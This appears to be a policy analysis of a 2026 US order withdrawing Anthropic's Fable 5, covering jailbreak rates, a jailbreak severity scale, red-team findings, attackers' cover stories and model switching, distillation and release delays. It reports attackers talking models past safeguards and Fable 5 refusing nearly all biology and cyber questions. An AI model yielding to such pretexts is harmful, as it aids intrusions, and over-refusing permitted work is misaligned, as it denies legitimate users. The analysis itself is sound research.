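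Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1, wrote complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, compared with 50 of 410 for the open-weight GLM-5.3. If the set-ups were comparable and GLM-5.3 never refuses, an attacker would have to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards about 23% of the time to do as well as with GLM-5.3. Anthropic's automated attacker got past Fable 5's safeguards 5% of the time, on easier tasks, and the company found Fable 5.1 about as robust. On these assumptions, an average attacker would do worse with Fable 5.1 than with GLM-5.3, even though the model behind Fable 5.1 wrote complete exploits more than four times as often.

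In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, the obvious alternative was Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.8%. Multiplying these scores by the automated attacker's success rates gives about 4% for Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 4.8. On these figures, the safeguards cancelled out the new model's lead. These estimates are rough because the automated attacker worked on simpler tasks, and its success rate against Fable 5 on something as hard as a browser exploit is probably lower.

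These averages don't describe a determined professional group very well, because a group that finds a working jailbreak can reuse it until Anthropic notices, rather than face 5% odds every time. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one method, and a criminal gang or an intelligence agency could easily spend that long. Fable 5 might be the most useful model on the market for such a group, provided the group could also avoid detection. The officials who feared that a better prompt would release the full abilities of Mythos 5 were worried about attackers of this kind, and the tests partly support their concern.

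There is much less evidence for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. If so, a breach would matter more than in cybersecurity, where rival models are nearly as capable. The announcement gives no figures on how well the biology classifier resists jailbreaks.

### What legitimate users lose

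Anthropic's launch figure of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions is an average over all kinds of users, and independent testers got very different results depending on the subject. The Batch reports that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8 in a broad set of tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

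The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days. A hospital or a law firm might object for similar reasons.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the heavy blocking. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argued that users should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was never going to sell the unguarded model to everyone. A user who gets the weaker model 5% of the time is still better off than one who gets it all the time. This is a good answer for most customers, but penetration testers and virologists gain almost nothing from the new model because nearly all of their work falls back to Opus 4.8. They don't lose anything they had before, though, whereas the June order took Fable 5 away from people who were already using it for other work.

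The bluntest safeguards were in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a narrower classifier, which in its own tests cut the number of biology questions passed to another model by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes on dual-use questions, for example about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, so researchers have to apply for separate, vetted access.

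The cyber safeguards have loosened too. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text of a program, which defenders usually have. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, the form outsiders usually get. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 also blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though more than the less capable Opus 5. These changes suggest that much of the original blocking was temporary and resulted from launching quickly, although some of it will remain as long as attackers and defenders ask the same questions.

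### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes and adds up the results:

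- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the top score.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. According to Anthropic, weaker models did the same things as those in the Amazon report, so the jailbreak in that report would presumably have been CJS-0.

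Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as serious. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

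The lower score makes sense for Log4Shell because defenders have had years to repair the flaw. It is harder to justify when the alternative is another dangerous product. Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 unlocked only the exploit-writing skill of Mythos Preview. In June it would have scored high for capability gain. By October attackers could download GLM-5.3, which has similar skill. The ratchet would then apply to safeguards too, and the same jailbreak would score low even though the world had become more dangerous.

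The objection is weaker if Anthropic uses the scale only to decide which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing new protects nobody. But Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide which vulnerability searches to allow, so improvements in rival tools can lead directly to looser safeguards. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the tools for comparison. Assessors could also score each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date, which would show whether its main score fell because the jailbreak became less harmful or because rival tools became more harmful.

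Another problem is that Anthropic grades itself. It drafted the scale, though with comments from partners that include some of its competitors, and it judges the jailbreaks that people report to it. Outsiders can check some of its claims, but not its private judgments about particular cases. AISI, Franco, and Timm and colleagues all tested Fable 5, and their results broadly agree with Anthropic's on cybersecurity. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was, but did not test the models.

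Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that in every one the model had given only help that Anthropic's policy allows. Yet in four of the sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic was right to dismiss these cases if the weaker model could have done the whole job alone, because Fable 5.1 would then have added nothing. Otherwise, the safeguards let the testers get valuable help through a series of allowed answers. Anthropic wrote that it expects weaker models to do as well unaided, but it did not report testing one alone on the same four tasks.

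## Records of what attackers and defenders use

Criminals and spies can choose which AI model to use, whereas testers attack the model a company gives them. Some of these attackers have left logs on unsecured servers, and AI companies publish reports on customers they ban. These records give a fair idea of which models attackers use and some idea of why.

### Attackers on closed models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says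 that they targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) adds that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

The group could have used a Chinese model that no American company could monitor. It chose Claude, whose developer could monitor the group and caught it. Presumably the operators thought Claude was better at the job, and a cover story was enough to get past its safeguards. So attackers don't always choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The case is weaker evidence about Fable 5, because the group did not have to get past classifiers as strong as Fable 5's in 2025.

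Attackers continued to use Claude in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets.

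All of these attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and its only misuse case involving them was distillation. The closest thing to a public count of attackers who would have lost something when the government withdrew Fable 5 is therefore zero. This fits the argument that informed attackers avoid a well-guarded model and use a weaker one.

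The finding is good evidence that misuse of Fable 5 was not common, but much weaker evidence that it never happened. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a little over nine weeks by the end of August. Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and a group skilled enough to get past the classifiers might also be able to hide from the monitoring. The company also chose its most notable cases, and it benefits if customers believe that nobody abuses its best model.

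Attackers also use other companies' closed models. The security company Check Point describes an attacker who ran Claude Code alongside OpenAI's GPT-4.1, broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took 400 million records. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes propagandists who used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres, hiding their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. OpenAI could not determine why they had chosen an American model over a Chinese one, but they thought it worth evading a national block to use it. Such evasion would also have been the weak point of a nationality rule like the one in the June order.

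An AI company sees only its own users, so Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 can show how attackers use Claude but not how many prefer other models. For example, Anthropic found Russian spies using Claude, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-source models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Both are probably right, but no company reports on attackers who run a model on their own machines, so published cases almost certainly understate the use of open-weight models.

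### Stolen and resold access

Some attackers use closed models through stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid AI service. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key saves the thief money and hides his identity, because his requests appear to come from the company that owns the key.

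Dealers resell this access at a discount, and some cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access, passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Another Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It said it wanted to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. At least some criminals will therefore put effort into reaching the most capable restricted model, even though weaker ones are easy to get. The attack also matters for schemes that admit only approved users, like the ones through which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 reached their first customers in June, because these schemes depend on the users keeping their keys safe.

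### ARTEX and cheap Chinese models

In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user types a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the program has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

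The NCSC then warned on 24 November that attacks using such tools had increased markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined the tools with cheap, efficient open models or with access from illegal resellers. The agency thus saw attackers using both ways around a developer's controls, but it gave no figures for how many used each.

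Check Point's researchers found ten ARTEX installations with exposed databases. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the installations mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. Three of the ten had American models set up. In a separate campaign, a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the targets.

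Ten installations are a small sample, and all belonged to people careless enough to expose their databases. ARTEX comes from China and several of its known users speak Chinese, so they may use DeepSeek for the same reasons as other Chinese programmers.

The FBI attributed DeepSeek's popularity with ARTEX users to its capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". The quotation comes from *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a version of the FBI's advisory on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. If it is accurate, weak safeguards were one attraction among several, and price may have mattered as much. Check Point studied one operator who spent about two weeks stealing Apple app-signing certificates. He obtained more than 300, three of them fully usable, for an estimated $700 to $1,500 in model fees. At the price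 ratio AISI found between DeepSeek V4-Pro and the comparable Opus 4.5, his operation would have cost more than $30,000 on Claude, unless he used a stolen API key.

CrowdStrike found attackers using ARTEX alongside Claude, an American model, against South Korean financial institutions in September and October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was therefore wrong when he went further than the FBI and told CNBC that all AI attacks come from Chinese models.

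Both petty criminals and state groups have adopted ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft's list of users includes Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies, and two groups tied to North Korea. On 5 December the FBI warned of largely automated campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, American officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to enter several government systems, including an unclassified one at the CIA. China rejects the allegation. Even if officials confirm it, the model used with ARTEX could be Chinese or American, since the framework works with both.

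Most of these attacks needed little of the skill that set the Mythos models apart. The NCSC stressed that attackers were using simple weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, such as guessable passwords, rather than new software flaws or even known, unpatched ones, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. One Chinese state-aligned group made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to Microsoft accounts in a single run, but in several attacks it still gained privileged access in under three hours. DeepSeek is good enough for work like this, so neither keeping Fable 5 off the market nor putting it back on sale would have made a difference. The autumn's records show hardly any sign of the danger that worried officials in June, which was a model writing sophisticated exploits for people who could not write them.

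### What attackers do after a refusal

Investigators have seen a few operators change models. On one of the ten exposed ARTEX installations, the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 blocked some of the work, and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. According to IT-Online, Opus 5.5 was the only model on which Check Point saw safeguards take effect.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented another case in more detail in July. A hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, exposed his tools and logs to the internet when he asked his AI agent to start a file server and it started one in his home directory. He had set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a service that hid his identity, but he ran his autonomous attacks on DeepSeek. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed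 was his. The logs showed only connection tests on Claude. Unit 42 concluded that the Western companies' controls "likely" led him to pick the most permissive model.

That inference is reasonable for OpenAI, which confirmed the refusals, but weaker for Claude, because there is no evidence in the logs that he asked it for anything harmful. He was also testing several Chinese models at the time, so he may just have been comparing models.

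Switching models helped the hacker little. DeepSeek found 84 servers running a vulnerable program, tried unsuccessfully to exploit them, then moved on to a more promising flaw in another program. That attack also failed, because none of the servers it checked had the required configuration. The hacker had more success by hand with ordinary tools, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 thought the automated attacks had come close and would have worked on less carefully configured targets. There is no evidence in this account that a better model would have got in.

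A third operator did benefit from switching models. For Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, researchers at the networking company Cisco studied logs that attackers had left behind. The operator, a Spanish speaker looking for weaknesses in apps inside the messaging service Telegram, spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

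The theory of displacement leaves uncertain whether an attacker refused by one model gives up or looks for another. In all three of these cases, the attacker looked for another. But investigators would rarely hear of attackers who gave up, since there would be no attack to investigate. The cases therefore show that switching happens and is easy, but not what share of refused attackers do it.

Many attackers never need to switch models. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection and that most of the operators it studied talked their way past refusals without sophisticated techniques. Its evidence comes from tools that leave logs on the user's machine, such as Claude Code and Gemini, and the operators may mostly have been using models with far weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Attackers seem to feel pressure to switch only when the safeguards are good, as the operator using Opus 5.5 did.

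There is even less evidence about bans than about refusals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that attackers can "hop between models" and gives the example of an influence operation that Anthropic had also disrupted. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this to mean that the operators had used both companies' products. They may have done so at the same time, so it is unclear whether a ban at one company drove them to the other. Other users in OpenAI's 2025 report planned with ChatGPT and carried out their schemes with different models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again found operators using different models at different stages. People who already use several models can easily switch to another when they lose access to one.

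Attackers who move to a Chinese model can sometimes still be monitored. The hacker in Zhuhai could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it privately, but he sent his requests to DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could in principle have noticed and banned him, as OpenAI did. DeepSeek did not stop him. A government could try to get the company to stop such users through diplomacy or pressure, but it doesn't have that option when an attacker runs the model at home.

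Withdrawing ARTEX had no visible effect. Its developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but users had already made more than 12,000 copies. VAPOR PANDA began its campaign with the program nine days later, and in early November the scanning company Censys still found 1,465 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. Withdrawing Fable 5 did stop people from using it, because nobody outside Anthropic had a copy. The ARTEX case is more like a developer trying to take back an open-weight model.

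### The 18 days in June

The June order caused none of the known switches. The recovered session in which DeepSeek attacked on its own for the hacker in Zhuhai dates from 7 May, a month before Fable 5 came out. Check Point's operator was using an Anthropic model other than Fable 5.

There also seems to be no public count of attacks that compares the weeks before 12 June with the shutdown and the weeks after it. The increase that the NCSC and the FBI describe began in August or September, when Fable 5 was on sale again. Blaming the model's return for the increase would be as wrong as crediting its absence for a quiet June. The release of ARTEX, a free tool that automates simple attacks, in July explains the timing much better.

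A count would probably not settle the question. Few attackers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before the order. Eighteen days is also short compared with the time investigators take to find an intrusion and identify the attacker's tools. If ten groups had moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 on 13 June, nobody might know yet.

Anthropic could have seen which suspicious users left, and OpenAI could have seen whether similar users arrived, but neither could have seen the whole movement. The companies could learn more by comparing their records for those weeks. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account, which shows that such comparisons are possible, at least for a single suspect. The combined records would still omit users who switched to a model on their own machines.

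### What defenders found and what they lost

Defenders leave better records than attackers because they publish the flaws they fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Other partners in Project Glasswing accounted for much of the spring's steep rise in recorded vulnerabilities, though weaker models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

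A fix protects people only once they install it. The hacker in Zhuhai benefited from the delay between a fix's release and its installation, or hoped to. The developers of the second program his agent attacked had already published corrected versions, but the agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China, probed roughly 40 of them and found three still running vulnerable versions. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits depended on the same kind of delay. Finding many new flaws can therefore help attackers for a while, if developers publish fixes faster than their customers install them. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much Glasswing has reduced risk, because that depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

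These repairs are less valuable in the short run because the autumn's attacks were simple. Fixing a subtle browser flaw does not stop an attacker who can guess an administrator's password. Glasswing's repairs matter more against attackers with models such as GLM-5.3, which can write real exploits. Such models had only just become available to everyone when Microsoft and the NCSC issued their warnings.

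The order of 12 June interrupted this work for some defenders. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that the order came just as the telecommunications company BT became the first British company to announce that it had joined Glasswing. No company seems to have publicly blamed the shutdown for a breach or for a repair that came too late. The open letter's claim that the order harmed defenders therefore rests on the signatories' professional judgement, which is some evidence, and on the fact that people had lost a tool they were using.

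Such harm would be hard to document even if it was serious. A security team that finds a flaw three weeks late cannot know that it would have found the flaw sooner with Mythos 5. The delay causes damage only if an attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime, and the victim would then have to connect the attack to the delay. Most three-week delays probably cause no damage, though a few might cause a great deal.

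Defenders also had substitutes. Talos recovered the logs of an apparently legitimate researcher who had used an AI model to help catalogue more than 40 findings for a company that had invited him to look for them. He followed written rules about which systems he could test, and the model complied throughout. Talos found several others like him. Such researchers could have continued their work in June with the models that remained available, perhaps more slowly.

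A developer can't always tell defenders from attackers. One of the extortionists Anthropic banned claimed that two of the companies he had broken into had paid him rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws.

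## Estimates of how holding a model back affects its rivals

Holding a model back might delay its substitutes, because rivals learn from the models they are trying to match. But the estimate that the June order could have gained 9 to 14 weeks before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits assumes that Z.ai would have worked just as fast without Fable 5 on sale. People who say that a capability "will be available elsewhere anyway" usually make a similar assumption, that substitutes arrive on a fixed schedule whatever American companies do.

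### How a release helps rivals

The most discussed way that holding a model back could affect rivals is by limiting distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation lets a rival copy the resulting skills without repeating all the attempts. In one experiment the article describes, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples produced by the company's best model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

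Rivals also copy methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months. Just knowing that the approach worked may have helped them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared.

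Suppliers also charge leading companies a premium for new training datasets and practice tasks, then often sell the same material more widely a few months later for much less. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls all these advantages "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind a leader.

Delaying a release blocks only some of this help. A company can't distil a model it has no access to, but it can still buy old datasets. It can also read the announcement, as anyone could with Mythos Preview.

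### What American companies have documented

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, mostly about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is some of the best evidence that the timing of a release matters to rivals.

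The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, so it has a reason to make the problem look serious, but others have also reported distillation by Chinese companies. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI and Google had done so. CyberScoop reported that in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become mainstream in industry, though it could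 not reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

According to the September report, Z.ai first tried to extract Fable 5's cyber capabilities, but found its defences harder to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. It also collected 770,609 exchanges from Opus 4.8 in ten days. Distillers, like attackers, can switch to a less guarded model, so withdrawing only the best-guarded one probably does little to slow them.

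### Where the 13 to 14 months come from

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. If this is right, following American work cuts the gap roughly in half.

The smaller number rests mainly on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often withhold their best models for months, and there is some evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would therefore personally add two months to the American lead. The headline figures appear to exclude these two months.

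The larger number is based on work by the Institute for Progress. According to ChinaTalk, the institute started with computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and past progress suggests that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used experiments such as the distillation of DeepSeek's R1 model to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

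These numbers are consistent if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and the two doublings from distillation are worth 6.5. If distillation were worth only one doubling, it would save 3.25 months, and if it were worth three, almost ten. The experiments can't rule out either. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 reduced the computing power needed several-fold on one set of science questions and roughly hundreds-fold on a mathematics test. It guessed that the reduction across many subjects was several-fold.

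The estimate also depends on what else makes China's lag shorter than expected from its supply of chips. The institute's figure for distillation accounts for nearly the whole difference between 13 months and the observed lag. That leaves little to be explained by cheaper datasets, copied methods or stolen secrets, which ChinaTalk thinks also help, or by Chinese companies using their chips better. ChinaTalk rejects this last explanation because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. That is a reasonable argument about who discovers new methods, but it doesn't show that both sides waste the same share of their computing power.

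Some people in the industry think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real gains. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write such data, but this would be slower and more expensive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February to be "very mixed".

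For cyberattack, the effect could be larger or smaller than average. It could be larger because writing exploits is a kind of programming, the area where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have copied most heavily. It could be smaller because a computer can check automatically whether code works, which makes programming one of the easier skills for a model to learn by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

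### What happened after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

ChinaTalk's argument for delay supposes that Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones, and that American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months while they keep developing more. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap between the two sides would stay about the same or even grow. ChinaTalk treats slowing development, for instance by limiting computing power, as a separate proposal that would reduce the American lead.

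Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched it at turning known flaws into exploits four to five months later, which is no longer than the usual lag. If Z.ai had needed to distil Mythos Preview to get this skill, the lack of public access should have made the lag longer.

This is only one case, and GLM-5.3 probably still trailed at long, unaided attacks. Z.ai may also have been able to train it well enough on the outputs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use. In that case, delays might still work if every leading American company joined in, but not if one company held back while the others kept selling, as happened under the June order.

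### A six-month hold, step by step

Suppose an American company finishes a well-guarded model today, and a foreign company will publish an equally capable open-weight model six months after the American release. Attackers do 20 units of harm a month with the guarded model, as in the earlier example of strong safeguards, and 300 with the open-weight model. They all prefer the open-weight model once it exists. These numbers are invented and leave out harm done with older models.

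| | Released today | Held six months, fixed rival schedule | Held six months, rival slips by half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model reaches the public | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Open-weight model appears | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| Harm in the first 12 months | 1,920 | 1,800 | 960 |
| Harm avoided by the hold | – | 120 | 960 |
| Public defenders' head start | 6 months | None | 3 months |

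If the rival's schedule is fixed, the hold prevents only the 120 units of harm that attackers would have done with the guarded model, and it does more harm than good if defenders lose more than 20 units a month by waiting. But if the rival slips by three months, attackers also spend three more months without the open-weight model, and the hold does more good than harm unless defenders lose more than 160 units a month. Most of this benefit comes from delaying the open-weight model, so it doesn't depend on whether the guarded model's safeguards would have failed.

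The hold shortens ordinary defenders' head start even if the rival's schedule slips. If the company released the model today, they could use it for six months before attackers had an unguarded equivalent. After a hold, they would get three months if the schedule slips and none if it doesn't. Selected defenders who have access from the beginning would get nine months if it slips and six if it doesn't.

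Holding a model back for longer brings diminishing returns. By ChinaTalk's figures, rivals with nothing to follow would be about seven months further behind than they are now, so even a two-year hold could not delay them by much more than seven months.

### The case against holding models back

American politicians often argue that any slowdown would help China. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian, who writes for ChinaTalk, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants AI development to slow but accepts that slowing by more than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

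This objection is stronger against slowing development than against delaying release. A company that keeps training while it holds a model back doesn't fall behind technically, at least at first, but it does lose income it needs for chips and staff. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but thinks it would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

Even a small shift could matter to the Chinese companies, though. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If customers moved 5% of their spending on the two American companies to those six, the Chinese companies' revenue would rise by about half. They would probably capture less than that, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

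The June shutdown gave customers a reason to consider switching. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 became unavailable, at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. By July, Chinese open-weight models made up seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, which connects customers to many companies' models. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* attributes their popularity to price. Epoch AI had warned in April that OpenRouter gives a misleading picture because most Claude customers probably don't use it. The ranking doesn't show that the shutdown made the cheaper models popular.

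Delays would also widen the gap between what AI companies have and what the public can use. Epoch AI expects companies to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. If they did this during a hold, they could move further ahead of everyone else while outside researchers were unable to examine the model. A hold would also distort the usual measure of China's progress, which compares release dates. In the example with a fixed schedule, the two models become public on the same day, so China would appear to have caught up even though the American company had finished its model six months earlier. Officials who relied on release dates might then end the hold for the wrong reason.

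A slower danger is that rivals might stop copying American models and learn to surpass them. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. Other rivals may reach the same conclusion if American companies cut off access, though they would still have far fewer chips for the experiments that original research requires. Chinese companies also learn from one another by building on models that DeepSeek has published, according to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. An American delay would affect this only indirectly.

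### Whether China will keep publishing weights

The substitute in the example appears because a foreign company chooses to publish its weights and its government allows the release. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can stop such releases, has so far chosen not to, and has not settled its policy. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

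Publishing weights benefits China by spreading Chinese technology, attracting investors and undercutting expensive American products. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves, so American chip controls may strengthen the motive to publish. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change Beijing's mind, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely.

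By July, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026). But it did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. Beijing therefore seems to have accepted the public release of a model with exploit-writing skills like those of Mythos Preview, or at least did not object in time.

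If China did close its best models, criminals would have to use older open-weight models or get past a Chinese company's controls. State hackers would presumably keep their access. The assumption that everyone will soon have substitutes would then be wrong, for reasons that have little to do with American release dates. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases.

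### What data would settle the matter

Chinese companies' training records would be the most direct evidence because they would show how much of each model's data came from American models and how well the model did without that data. The companies are unlikely to publish these records. American companies could more easily disclose when they finished each model, which would let researchers measure the lag from completion rather than release.

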